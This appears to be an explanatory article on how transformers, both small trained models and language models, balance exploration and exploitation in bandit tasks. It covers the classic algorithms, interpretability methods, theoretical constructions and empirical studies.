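# How transformers choose between exploring and exploiting in bandit tasks

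## The bandit problem and the tools for looking inside a transformer

A multi-armed bandit is a decision problem in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and each arm gives rewards from its own unknown distribution. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine, and the player faces a row of machines that look identical but pay out differently. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, traces the original application to medical trials, where each treatment is an arm and each patient is a pull. The doctor wants to find the best treatment while harming as few patients as possible. Choosing headlines or advertisements for a website is the same kind of problem.

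The agent sees only the reward of the arm it chose, so if it always plays arm 1, it never finds out whether arm 2 is better. It therefore has to use some pulls for exploration, which means trying arms to learn about them. It can use the rest for exploitation, which means choosing the arm that looks best on the evidence so far.

Researchers now give this game to transformers, the type of neural network behind today's large language models. Some are small networks trained from scratch on bandit games. Others are general-purpose language models that receive the rules and the history of play as text and answer with the name of an arm. The model's weights stay the same throughout the game, so it can learn about the arms only from its input, which is called in-context learning. The choices alone show how well a model plays. Interpretability researchers, who study the computation inside a network,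 also want to know what the model computes before each choice and whether the resulting behavior counts as exploration.

### Regret and four rules for choosing

The usual measure of success is regret, the expected reward lost by not always choosing the best arm. Write μ(a) for the true mean reward of arm a, μ* for the highest of these means, and a_t for the arm chosen in round t. After T rounds the regret is

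R(T) = μ*·T − [μ(a_1) + μ(a_2) + … + μ(a_T)]

Regret measures the expected reward an agent loses by not choosing the best arm, so it depends on the agent's choices and not on its luck. If one arm gives a reward of 1 on 60% of pulls and the other on 40%, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.2 to the regret, even when that pull happens to give a reward. The most important property of regret is how it grows over time. If it grows linearly, the agent keeps making the same mistake at the same rate forever. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that regret grows at least logarithmically under any good rule, so a rule that achieves logarithmic growth is about as good as possible in the long run.

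Four rules recur in the experiments on transformers. Below, m(a) is the average reward from arm a so far, n(a) is the number of times the agent has pulled it, and t is the total number of pulls.

The greedy rule pulls each arm once and then always takes the arm with the largest m(a). It can get permanently stuck on the worse arm. With the 60% and 40% arms, the probability that the better arm gives no reward on its first pull while the worse arm gives one is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The better arm's average is then 0 and the worse arm's average can never fall to 0, so greedy keeps pulling the worse arm and loses 0.2 a round on average. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) uses greedy as a baseline that fails, and notes that the probability of such a failure falls slowly, no faster than 1/√n, when the agent starts with n pulls of every arm.

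Epsilon-greedy adds some noise:

with probability 1 − ε, choose the arm with the largest m(a); with probability ε, choose an arm at random

With a constant ε, the algorithm keeps trying worse arms at the same rate even after the best arm is clear, so regret again grows linearly. In *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002) proved that regret grows only logarithmically if ε shrinks in proportion to 1/t. But to set this schedule, the designer must know beforehand roughly how far apart the best two arms are.

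The same paper introduced UCB1, the standard form of the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, which needs no such knowledge:

choose the arm with the largest m(a) + √(2 ln t / n(a))

The second term is a bonus for arms the agent has rarely tried. It shrinks each time the agent pulls the arm and grows slowly while the agent pulls others. Its size comes from a bound on sampling error. For rewards between 0 and 1, the chance that the average of n rewards falls short of the true mean by more than c is at most e^(−2nc²). Setting c = √(2 ln t / n) makes this bound t^(−4), which is tiny after even a few dozen pulls. The score is thus an optimistic estimate that the true mean rarely exceeds. Slivkins justifies adding the two terms by noting that a high score means either that the arm has given high rewards or that the agent has hardly explored it, and both are good reasons to pull it.

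Thompson sampling works with probabilities throughout. The agent starts with a prior, a distribution over each arm's possible payoff rates, and updates it after every reward to obtain a posterior. It then draws one value per arm from the posteriors and picks the arm with the highest draw. For arms that pay either 0 or 1, with a uniform prior that treats every payoff rate as equally likely, the rule is

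draw θ(a) from Beta(1 + wins, 1 + losses) for each arm; choose the arm with the largest θ(a)

where the Beta distribution is a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 that narrows as the evidence mounts. Thompson proposed the method in 1933, in the first paper on the bandit problem. A proof that its regret grows only logarithmically arrived in 2012, according to *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012).

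These guarantees do not establish which rule performs best in practice. Auer and colleagues compared epsilon-greedy with a shrinking epsilon to refined versions of UCB on seven problems with two or ten arms, for 100,000 plays each. Epsilon-greedy almost always came first with the best possible tuning, but its performance deteriorated quickly with poor tuning.

### One history, different choices

For example, after 20 pulls in a game with two arms, arm A might have given a reward on 9 of 15 pulls and arm B on 2 of 5.

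| Rule | Arm A | Arm B | Chance of picking B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0% |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 5% |
| UCB1 | 0.60 + 0.63 = 1.23 | 0.40 + 1.09 = 1.49 | 100% |
| Thompson sampling | draw from Beta(10, 7) | draw from Beta(3, 4) | about 23% |

Greedy takes A because its average of 0.60 is higher than B's 0.40. UCB1 takes B because B's larger bonus outweighs its lower average. (The UCB1 scores exceed 1, the maximum payoff rate, but only their order matters.) Thompson sampling usually takes A, but it takes B in somewhat more than one round in five because B's curve is wide enough to produce the higher draw that often.

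The size of the bonus is a design choice that can change which arm UCB picks. Krishnamurthy and colleagues use √(1/n) in their UCB baseline, a smaller bonus that tends to work well in practice. On this history, it gives A a score of 0.858 and B 0.847, so their version of UCB picks A. Choosing A here is therefore not enough to show that a model is greedy.

### Directed and random exploration

UCB1 and epsilon-greedy both sometimes choose B, but for different reasons. UCB1 favors arms whose values are uncertain, which is called directed exploration. Epsilon-greedy uses random exploration, meaning it sometimes picks an arm at random regardless of how uncertain that arm's value is.

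UCB1 and epsilon-greedy respond differently to a small change in the history. If B has paid 6 times in 15 pulls instead of 2 times in 5, its average is still 0.40, but that average is based on three times as many pulls. UCB1 now picks A, which scores 1.27 to B's 1.07. Epsilon-greedy still picks B 5% of the time.

Thompson sampling fits neither definition well. Its choices are random, yet the amount of randomness depends on the evidence: with B at 6 in 15, its chance of picking B drops from 23% to 14%. Tomov, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies*, count it as random exploration of a sophisticated sort, in which the noise grows with the total uncertainty about the options. Their study of 31 people in a brain scanner offers a useful way to tell the strategies apart. Each arm carried a label, either "safe" (the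 same reward every time) or "risky" (rewards that vary around a mean). When one arm is risky and the other safe, UCB predicts a shift in preference towards the risky one. When both are risky, Thompson sampling predicts choices that depend less sharply on which arm is better. Tomov and colleagues put the two effects into one formula for the probability of choosing option 1:

P(choose 1) = Φ(w₁·V + w₂·RU + w₃·V/TU)

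Here V is the difference between the two estimated values, RU (relative uncertainty) is the difference between their standard deviations, and TU (total uncertainty) is the square root of the sum of their variances. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. The weight w₂ measures directed exploration, and w₃ measures Thompson-style randomness. In the two-armed example, V is 0.16 and TU is 0.21 for A against B. Setting w₃ to 1 and the other weights to 0 gives B a 22% chance of being chosen, very close to the exact figure for Thompson sampling.

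All three weights were above zero for the human players, so people seem to mix the strategies. The evidence was stronger for directed exploration. In a simple comparison of risky pairs with safe pairs, the loss of sharpness that Thompson sampling predicts was in the expected direction but just missed significance (p = 0.07).

*A causal role for right frontopolar cortex* describes another design, the Horizon Task, in which the experimenter controls what the player knows by dictating the first few pulls. The player sees either one result from one arm and three from the other, or two from each. The horizon is the number of free choices that remain, and exploration is worth more when it is long. When the player has seen unequal numbers of results, a stronger preference for the less-known arm at long horizons indicates directed exploration. When the numbers are equal, neither arm offers more information,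 so picking the arm with the lower average more often at long horizons indicates noise.

The difference matters for a measurement that researchers often take from language models. Action entropy expresses how spread out an agent's choice probabilities are:

H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

The entropy of the agent's choice is zero when the agent is certain to pick one arm, and with two arms it reaches its maximum of 1 bit when both are equally likely. Entropy is an unreliable measure of exploration. In the example, Thompson sampling has an entropy of 0.78 bits, epsilon-greedy has 0.29, and greedy and UCB1 both have exactly zero, even though greedy never explores and UCB1 explores constantly.

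UCB1 explores without randomness because the history of pulls and rewards determines each choice. After 20 pulls, it picks B with certainty. If B gives no reward, the scores become 1.34 for B and 1.24 for A, so UCB1 picks B again. If B gives no reward a second time, the scores become 1.23 for B and 1.24 for A, and UCB1 returns to A.

An agent's choices can also have high entropy when it has nothing left to explore. An agent that has pulled two equally good arms 1,000 times each may split its choices evenly, though it will learn almost nothing more from either. For language models, entropy also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software samples from the model's output probabilities. Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran most of their language-model trials of interest at temperature 0, where the model always gives its top answer, because any exploration that remains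 must then be deliberate.

### Why bandits suit interpretability

In a bandit task, researchers can write down the intermediate results that a correct choice requires, which nobody can do for most of what a language model does. When the arms pay 0 or 1 and are independent of one another, the number of wins and losses on each arm contains everything in the history that is relevant to the choice, and the order of the rewards does not matter. A researcher can use these counts to calculate the averages, uncertainties and UCB bonuses exactly for any history, then look for them inside the network.

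The same choice can also be described in many ways. Krishnamurthy and colleagues presented their bandits either as buttons to press or as advertisements to show, and gave the history either as a raw list or as a summary of each arm. With other variations, this made 32 prompt designs, all with the same underlying arithmetic. If something inside the model represents how uncertain arm B is, it should persist when the prompt changes from buttons to advertisements. If it doesn't, it probably tracks the wording.

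A model may play a bandit task well without computing anything the researcher is looking for. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) distinguish work that starts from concepts and looks for the matching parts of a network from work that starts from the parts and asks what they do. Most bandit studies are of the first kind, so they can miss how a network works if it solves the problem some other way. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) through a Fourier transform, a method that researchers recognised only after taking the network apart.

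The histories themselves are the other problem. A sensible agent pulls good arms more often, so in the records of its play a high average and a high count go together. Arm A in the example has both. A researcher who finds a signal for "A is valuable" may have found one for "A appears often". Even a known algorithm's behaviour depends heavily on where the history came from. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran UCB for a single choice on each of a set of 30-round histories, it picked the least-tried arm in 46% of the histories from uniformly random play, but in only 9% of those UCB itself had generated. Researchers can separate the two signals by composing the histories by hand, as in the Horizon Task, so that averages and counts vary independently.

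### How a transformer turns a history into a choice

A transformer reads its input as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which starts the residual stream at that token's position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. Every layer reads from it and adds its result to it, but the stream itself does no processing. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

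Each layer consists of an attention block followed by a feed-forward block. In the notation of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, and leaving out some rescaling steps, a layer changes the stream x as follows:

x_mid = x + attention(x)
x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

The attention block contains several attention heads, which move information between positions. A head compares the current position with each earlier one, gives the positions weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted average of their information to the current position. A head could plausibly use this to average the past rewards of a single arm, which is most of what a UCB score requires. The feed-forward block works on each position separately and transforms what the heads have gathered.

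At the last position, the model converts the stream into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The logits determine the probability of each possible next token. In a bandit game where the model answers directly, the relevant quantity is the difference between the logits for the two arms' names. At temperature 1, a model that imitated Thompson sampling on the example history would need a logit for A about 1.2 higher than the logit for B.

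Because every layer only adds to the stream, a researcher can stop the computation at any layer, read the vector, change it and let the run continue. Interpreting the vector is harder. Elhage and colleagues point out that its individual coordinates have no special status, since one could rotate the whole space and adjust the weights to match without changing the model's behaviour. Single neurons are not much easier to interpret, because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space, nearly at right angles to the others. The methods below therefore mostly work with directions.

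### Four methods and their limits

A probe is a simple model trained to predict a quantity from a network's activations, the numbers it computes during a run. A linear probe predicts ŷ = w·x + b, where x is the vector of activations. To look for B's uncertainty, a researcher would run the transformer on thousands of histories, record x at some layer, fit w and b to the known uncertainties, and check the predictions on histories not used in the fitting. Accurate predictions show that the layer contains the information in a form that a linear function can read.

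A successful probe is limited evidence that the model computes the quantity. The history is in the prompt, so the activations are bound to contain some information about the counts. If the prompt is a summary that states "average 0.40", a probe that recovers 0.40 shows little more than that the model read the number. A good prediction also doesn't mean that later layers use the quantity. Sharkey and colleagues list among the field's open problems that probes detect correlations in activations, not causal variables.

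Researchers can intervene on a transformer's activations by adding a steering vector v during a run, x → x + αv, where α sets the strength. A common way to obtain v is to average the activations over two sets of inputs, such as histories with high and with low uncertainty, and subtract one average from the other. If adding v changes the model's choices, and adding a random vector of equal length barely changes them, then the direction v can influence the choice.

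Steering the model along a direction doesn't show that the model relies on that direction in normal operation. A strong push can move the activations into a region they never reach on their own, which may just make the model's choices noisier. In a bandit, noisier choices look much like exploration, because the model starts to pick the arm with the lower average. The pair of histories from earlier can help distinguish the two. A vector that increases directed exploration should raise the probability of choosing B more when B's record is 2 in 5 than when it is 6 in 15. A vector that only adds noise should not produce this difference.

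Activation patching replaces activations in one run with those from another. For example, two summary prompts might differ only in the number of pulls for arm B, with 5 in the first and 15 in the second, and give B an average of 0.40 in both. The researcher copies the activation at one layer and position from the second run into the first and checks whether the preference between the arms moves towards that of the second run. If it does, that activation carries information related to the number of pulls, and this information affects the answer. Patching uses values that the model itself produced, so it distorts the computation less than a strong steering vector does, but mixing two runs can still create a combination of activations that no real input would produce.

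Patching can locate an influence but not identify the information behind it, because the patched vector contains everything the model had stored at that spot. A stricter version swaps only the part along a probe's direction, which tests whether the quantity the probe found causes the effect. Even when a patch has no effect, the model may still use the information, because another path through the network may carry a copy.

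A sparse autoencoder (SAE) helps when the researcher does not know which direction to look for. It is a separate network, trained while the transformer's weights stay fixed, that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few active features from a large set:

f = ReLU(W_enc·x + b), x̂ = W_dec·f + c

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training pushes the reconstruction x̂ to be close to x while keeping most entries of f at zero. Each feature has its own direction, and ideally each responds to one recognisable thing. The researcher names a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it.

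A feature's name is a hypothesis, since a feature that fires on histories with rarely tried arms might represent uncertainty, small numbers, or the beginning of a game. Sharkey and colleagues divide this work into decomposing the network, describing the components, and validating the descriptions, and an SAE performs only the decomposition. To learn whether a feature affects the choice, a researcher has to switch it off or turn it up and observe what the model does. The SAE also reconstructs the model's activations imperfectly, so its features may miss something that affects the choice.

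### Three grades of claim

The methods support three claims of increasing strength, and reports of "exploration inside the model" are easy to misread if these claims are confused. The weakest claim is that a researcher can decode a quantity from the activations, which a probe is enough to show. A stronger claim is that the model uses the quantity. Showing this takes an intervention in which changing the quantity, with everything else held fixed, changes the choice. The strongest claim is that the model uses the quantity as a named algorithm would. To support it, the choice must change in the direction and by the amount that the algorithm prescribes, across many different histories.

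The number of pulls is a good test case. In a raw list of the example game, the name "A" appears 15 times and "B" 5 times. Transformers often contain induction heads, which are attention heads that copy earlier tokens, and a model might favour A merely because its name appears more often. A probe would find the number of pulls in such a model, and changing that number inside the model would change its choice. UCB also uses the number of pulls, but all else equal, more pulls lower an arm's UCB score, whereas they make this model more likely to choose the arm. It would therefore be wrong to describe the model as computing a UCB score.

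UCB1 makes two more testable predictions. It adds the bonus to the average, so raising an arm's bonus by 0.1 should have the same effect as raising its average by 0.1. An arm's bonus should also grow slowly while the arm goes unpulled.

UCB and Thompson sampling can be told apart by how they respond to uncertainty about the leading arm. For example, arm B might have paid 6 times in 15 pulls, while arm A has paid either 9 times in 15 or 3 times in 5. A averages 0.60 in both cases, but that average is less certain after only 5 pulls. Under UCB1, the extra uncertainty widens A's lead over B in score from 0.20 to about 0.66. Under Thompson sampling, it lowers the chance of picking A from 86% to 77%. If a researcher raises the model's internal uncertainty about the leading arm and the model then picks that arm more often, the result favours UCB. If the model picks it less often, Thompson sampling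 is the better description.

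## Small transformers trained to make choices

A user called Theresa T submitted *Caught Red-Bandit* to Apart Research's Interpretability Hackathon, a weekend contest in November 2022. The team built a bandit "gym", a program in which an agent picks arms and receives rewards, to help people understand how a transformer makes strategic decisions. They called the project novel because earlier interpretability research on transformers had focused on how models understand language. Their three-sentence description reports no results.

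### A gridworld model small enough to take apart

A decision transformer learns from recorded games to predict the player's next action. At each step, the record also includes the reward-to-go, which is the total reward the player went on to collect from that point. After training, the user can set this number high to make the model imitate players who did well, or low to make it imitate players who did badly.

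Joseph Bloom, in *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, trained such models on a grid with moving obstacles. The agent can turn left, turn right or step forward, and it sees a 7-by-7 patch of squares. Reaching the goal square gives a reward of up to 1, which shrinks with time. Walking into a wall or an obstacle gives −1 and ends the game. Bloom first trained a separate agent by reinforcement learning (training in which rewards shape behaviour), then used the games it played during training, good and bad, as the records.

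The model Bloom analysed had one layer, two attention heads and a residual stream of 128 dimensions. With the reward-to-go at 0.90, it avoided walls and obstacles and went to the goal. At 0, it avoided walls, obstacles and the goal. At −1, it walked into obstacles and avoided the goal. It still avoided walls, even though hitting one would also have earned the requested −1.

To find out which parts produced these behaviours, Bloom replaced the output of one component at a time with its average. Without head 1, the model walked into obstacles even at a reward-to-go of 0.90. Without head 0, it entered the goal from above at a reward-to-go of −1, and without the feed-forward block it entered from the left.

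The model avoids obstacles using head 1, which switches its attention between two tokens. When the square ahead is empty, the head can attend to the reward-to-go token, which pushes the model towards stepping forward. When the square isn't empty, the head attends to the token that describes the scene. A high object code there for the square ahead then lowers the logit for stepping forward, and the feed-forward block strengthens this effect.

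Early versions of the model avoided the goal as well as the obstacles, a side effect of the object codes. The environment stores an obstacle as 6 and the goal as 8, and Bloom fed these numbers in directly, so an obstacle's input value was three quarters of the goal's. In the final version, Bloom estimated how far the square ahead directly favours "forward" over "right": −3.17 for a wall, 0.14 for an obstacle and 1.42 for the goal. This explains why the model needs head 1 for obstacles but hardly needs it for walls.

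Bloom calls the analysis a proof of concept, not rigorous evidence, and chose the training settings partly to make the model easy to interpret. The analysis also has a more basic limit as evidence about exploration, because the model sees only the current scene and so cannot learn from its earlier moves, which a bandit player has to do.

### Predicting the best arm

Lin, Bai and Mei (2024), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, describe two ways to train a transformer on bandit histories. In algorithm distillation, the model learns to predict the arm that an existing algorithm such as UCB pulled next. It therefore copies that algorithm, and if the algorithm plays badly, so does the model. In decision pretraining, which Jonathan Lee and colleagues introduced in 2023, the model learns to predict the arm that is truly best:

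1. Draw a payoff rate for each arm at random from a prior.
2. Let some player, possibly one that chooses at random, play the game and record the history.
3. Label every point in the history with the best arm, which the computer knows because it drew the rates.
4. Adjust the transformer's weights to raise the probability it gives to that label.

The loss on a history H is −log p(a* | H), where a* is the best arm and p is the model's output. The loss contains no reward for exploring, and the model is never trained on the results of its own choices. Yet a model that minimises this loss perfectly and samples its actions from its output performs Thompson sampling.

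The reason is that many different bandits can produce the same history, and they don't all have the same best arm. Averaged over these bandits, the loss on H is

−Σ P(a is best | H) · log p(a | H)

This sum is smallest when p(a | H) equals P(a is best | H) for every arm. In the earlier example, arm A gave a reward in 9 of 15 pulls and arm B in 2 of 5. With uniform priors, B is the better arm in about 23% of the bandits that could have produced this history. A model that gives B a probability of 23% has an average loss of 0.54. A more confident model that gives B only 5% has an average loss of 0.73, because its loss is much higher when B is the better arm.

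Thompson sampling takes the arm with the highest posterior draw, so it picks B with the posterior probability that B is best, which is the same 23%. Lee and colleagues proved the general result, and Lin and colleagues build on it.

The player in step 2 can play badly, but it must choose without access to the hidden rates. If it used them, its choices would reveal the answer, and the model could learn to favour whichever arm the player pulled most. The prior also matters, because the model learns the posterior only for the kind of bandits in its training data.

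The last requirement is sampling. Mukherjee, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *Pretraining Decision Transformers with Reward Prediction for In-Context Multi-task Structured Bandit Learning*, describe a version that samples with an adjustable temperature. A temperature of 0.5 would lower B's chance in the example from 23% to about 8%, and a temperature of 0 would make the model always pick A. The network's computation is the same at any temperature. It represents how likely each arm is to be best, and sampling turns this into exploration.

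### How attention could compute a UCB score

The construction below illustrates how a transformer could calculate UCB1 and does not describe any trained model. Suppose the input is a start token followed by one token for each past round, containing the arm's name and the reward. The model chooses an arm at the final position.

An attention head first gives every position a score s and then turns the scores into weights by a function called softmax:

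weight of position i = e^(s_i) / Σ e^(s_j)

A head for arm B gives the same score to all of B's tokens and a very low score to everything else. If the history contains n pulls of B, each of B's tokens gets a weight of 1/n. The head copies the reward from each token, so its output is B's average reward, m(B).

This head loses the number of pulls. Its output is 0.40 for 2 rewards in 5 pulls and also for 6 rewards in 15, because the weights sum to one however many tokens share them. UCB needs the count, so a second head gives the start token the same score as B's tokens. Now n + 1 positions share the weight equally. If the head copies a 1 from the start token and a 0 from every other token, its output is

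u = 1/(n + 1)

A later feed-forward block can recover the count from this number, since n = 1/u − 1 and therefore 1/n = u/(1 − u). Another head that spreads its weight over the start token and all past rounds gives 1/(t + 1), where t is the total number of pulls. The bonus is then

√(2 ln t · u/(1 − u))

A feed-forward block can only approximate this curve, but with enough neurons the approximation can be close over the range that the game requires. The example history gives the following values:

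| Arm | First head: m | Second head: u | Recovered 1/n | Bonus | UCB1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1/16 | 1/15 | 0.63 | 1.23 |
| B | 0.40 | 1/6 | 1/5 | 1.09 | 1.49 |

The final step multiplies the scores by a large constant to produce the logits. The scores differ by 0.26, so a constant of about 17.5 gives B a probability of 99%.

A researcher could test this construction by blocking the second head from attending to the start token. That head's output would fall to 0, so the recovered 1/n would also be 0 and the bonus would disappear. The model should then pick A, as the greedy rule does, while the first head still computes both averages correctly.

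A trained network might also mix the two quantities. If the start token's score is ln 2 higher than a reward token's, it gets twice the weight. A head that copies ½ from the start token will then return (wins + 1)/(n + 2). For B this is 3/7, the mean of the Beta(3, 4) posterior that Thompson sampling uses. A probe for B's average reward would probably do well on this head, although the head's output also depends on the count.

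### Proofs that suitable weights exist

Lin and colleagues proved that transformers can approximate UCB and Thompson sampling in linear bandits. In a linear bandit, each action is a list of numbers, and its expected reward is a weighted sum of those numbers with unknown weights. An ordinary bandit is the special case in which each action has its own weight.

The theorem on UCB concerns a slightly randomised version called soft LinUCB. For a game with T rounds and A actions, there is a transformer whose log-probabilities differ from those of soft LinUCB by at most a chosen ε, for every action and in every round. It needs at most 4A heads per layer, and its number of layers grows roughly as √T. The layers estimate the unknown weights by gradient descent, and each step brings the estimate closer to the regression solution that LinUCB uses. A second theorem gives a similar result for Thompson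 sampling with Gaussian priors and noise, which holds with high probability. The transformer again needs about √T layers, and its number of heads grows with A times the fourth root of T. It must also compute a matrix square root, which Thompson sampling needs to draw samples with the right spread.

Lin and colleagues extended the approach to Markov decision processes, where actions also change the situation the agent faces next. They showed that when an episode has H steps, a transformer with 2H + 8 layers can carry out a soft version of UCB-VI, a UCB algorithm for these processes.

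The attention in these proofs uses ReLU instead of the softmax used in most language models, and it divides by the total number of positions, so its weights don't have to sum to one. A head of this type can return B's share of all positions directly, without the start-token trick.

These theorems show that suitable weights exist. Training starts from random weights and changes them to reduce the loss on a finite set of histories, so it can stop at a different solution that fits those histories equally well, or nearly so. For example, if every training game lasts 200 rounds, a network can learn a rule for when to stop trying new arms that works only for games of that length. Lin and colleagues explain in their discussion of limitations that their constructions match the target algorithm on every input, but their guarantee for a trained transformer covers only the distribution of histories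 it was trained on.

The sizes also give little reason to expect a real model to contain the construction. For 200 rounds, √T is about 14, but the transformer in the paper's experiments had 8 layers. This does not contradict the theorems, which leave out constant and logarithmic factors and give only a sufficient size. A smaller network may well solve the task in some other way.

Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, went further and proved something about training as well. They studied SARSA, an algorithm that learns the value q of each action from temporal-difference (TD) errors. The TD error is the gap between what the agent received plus what it expects next, and what it had predicted:

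δ = r + γ·q(next situation, next action) − q(situation, action)

Here γ discounts future reward and α is the step size. The value q is a sum of the features φ weighted by w, and SARSA updates w by adding the average of α·δ·φ over the recorded steps.

A single attention block can compute the SARSA update in one pass. The input has one column for each step, with the features of the current action, the discounted features of the next action and the reward. The last column contains w. Liang and Lai choose the attention weights so that the score between the last column and each step equals that step's δ. The head multiplies each step's α·φ by its score and averages the results to get the update. This works because the block uses linear attention, without softmax, so its scores can be negative. Softmax weights are always positive, so a softmax head could not represent the negative δ of a lower-than-expected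 reward this way.

They prove that training converges to such weights exponentially fast if it starts close enough to a solution with certain blocks of the weights at zero, the training games are varied enough, and the target at each step is the SARSA update itself. In experiments on randomly generated games, the transformers learned weights with the predicted structure and brought policies close to the best possible returns on new games.

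This is much stronger evidence than an existence proof, but it doesn't concern the choice between exploring and exploiting. The transformer learns to output new values for w, and a separate epsilon-greedy rule uses them to pick actions in the training games, so all the exploration in those games comes from outside the network.

### Trained transformers against posterior sampling

Lin and colleagues trained a small transformer with the GPT-2 design (an early OpenAI language model) on games with five arms and rewards of 0 or 1. The transformer had 4 heads per layer and a 32-dimensional residual stream. The training set contained 100,000 histories of 200 rounds, half from a player that chose at random and half from Thompson sampling, with the best arm as the label. Over 500 test games, the transformer's regret closely followed that of Thompson sampling, as the theory predicts. UCB did better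 than both. Lin and colleagues also trained another transformer to copy LinUCB on linear bandits, and its regret was close to LinUCB's and lower than that of Thompson sampling.

The two transformers resembled different algorithms because they had different targets. But matching regret is weak evidence that a transformer and an algorithm perform the same computation, since two players can lose the same amount through different mistakes. Lin and colleagues also found that their transformers did not generalise well to shifted reward distributions or longer games. The formula for Thompson sampling works for any number of pulls, so a failure on longer games suggests that the network had learned something narrower.

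The transformer also trains on histories from another player, but when it plays, it has to continue histories that it produced itself. The guarantee from Lin and colleagues weakens as these two kinds of history become less alike. It contains a ratio that measures how much more likely the target algorithm is to produce a history than the training player was. If the target has no randomness and the player chooses between two arms by coin toss, this ratio doubles every round and reaches 2^200 after 200 rounds, which makes the guarantee useless.

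Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Training and Generalization of Pretrained Transformer for Sequential Decision Making*, trained the transformer partly on its own play. In one experiment, the first 50 of 130 training iterations used histories from a fixed player. In the remaining 80, two thirds of the histories came from the current version of the transformer. Including the transformer's own play made training more effective.

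They then compared the trained model with the Bayes-optimal decision function, which gives the best possible prediction of the optimal action from a history. This function depends on the loss. For a choice among separate arms with the loss used above, it is posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling. For actions on a continuous scale, such as prices, it gives the posterior mean of the optimal action under squared error and the posterior median under absolute error. In plots of individual games, the transformer's decisions followed this function closely. The best action in these games changes from round to round, so the plots are not direct evidence about ordinary bandits.

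Sampling and averaging affect exploration differently. Wang and colleagues proved that averaging can lead to linear regret in some linear bandits and pricing problems. Suppose a seller believes that one of two demand curves is correct, and the curves cross at the average of their best prices. A seller who charges that average will see the same sales under either curve, so they learn nothing and charge the same wrong price forever. Sampling avoids this because it sometimes tries one curve's best price and sometimes the other's. Wang and colleagues did not see such failures in their experiments, and suggest that small errors in the trained network add enough noise to reveal the right answer, which would be unintended random exploration.

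On bandits with 20 arms, Wang and colleagues' transformer had lower regret after 100 rounds than UCB and Thompson sampling. This is possible even if training can at best turn it into a Thompson sampler, partly because it had learned which bandits were likely, while the standard algorithms started without knowledge of the training distribution. Wang and colleagues also say that it behaved more greedily, which helps in short games because there is little time left to use new information. UCB and Thompson sampling aim for good long-run results and choose poor arms more often in the early rounds. Lower regret alone does not separate the effect of prior knowledge from that of greediness. A fairer test of greediness would give Thompson sampling the same prior and compare how often it and the transformer pick uncertain arms.

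### Exploration from a greedy objective

Mukherjee and colleagues train a transformer to predict the reward of every arm, with squared error as the loss, rather than to identify the best arm. The model then pulls the arm with the highest prediction. They report that this greedy rule explores implicitly, in two phases. The arms share a hidden structure across tasks, so a reward from one arm changes the predictions for others. The model may therefore switch to an untried arm because that arm's predicted reward has risen. This looks like directed exploration, but the choice does not take uncertainty into account. They acknowledge that the greedy version may explore too little, and they offer a variant that adds some randomness. When they introduced new arms that broke the shared structure, the method failed to learn that structure.

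In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) proposed three general conditions under which a purely greedy objective produces exploration: the same environment must recur, so that information stays useful; the agent must remember earlier results; and training must credit actions for rewards that arrive much later.

The agent was Llama 3.2 3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters, rather than a small network trained from scratch. A limited set of additional weights were trained on records of random play to predict the value of each action, with no bonus for exploring. In the bandit experiments, the agent chose among three arms that gave a reward of 0 or 1. Each arm's reward probability stayed fixed for a block of episodes. After each episode, a new block began with probability 1/n, so blocks lasted n episodes on average. With a discount of 0.9 between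 episodes, a reward ten episodes later still counted for about 35% of its value.

The scores below are the reward per block, scaled so that random play scores 0 and always choosing the best arm scores 1.

| Average block length n | Epsilon-greedy | Thompson sampling | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.499 | 0.614 | 0.704 |
| 10 | 0.354 | 0.339 | 0.509 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.092 | 0.325 |
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.066 | 0.043 |

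When blocks contained a single episode, the transformer had nothing to learn and did no better than chance, within the margin of error. Longer blocks raised its score, as the first condition predicts. Memory size also affected the score, but a larger memory did not always raise it. With n at 30, the score was 0.704 for a memory of 1,024 tokens, 0.792 for 256, 0.574 for 128 and 0.547 for 64. It fell to around zero (−0.052) only at 32 tokens.

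The result with a discount of 0.9 is less surprising than the word "greedy" suggests, because an agent that maximises reward over a whole block can raise its later rewards by trying uncertain arms early. A discount of 0 is more interesting, because only the immediate reward counts and information has no value. Rentschler and Roberts found that performance with this discount barely fell in the bandit, but fell from 0.670 to 0.408 in a gridworld where the agent had to find a goal over several steps.

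They attribute the bandit result to what they call pseudo-Thompson sampling. A network trained to predict immediate reward would normally output the average reward. They suggest that small, irrelevant differences in a long history push the transformer's prediction up or down, much like a random draw from the distribution of plausible rewards. Choosing the action with the highest prediction would then resemble Thompson sampling. To support this, they ran many trials with the same payoff rates but different random histories at the start, and measured the entropy of the actions across trials. The entropy was high at first and fell as the agent gathered evidence.

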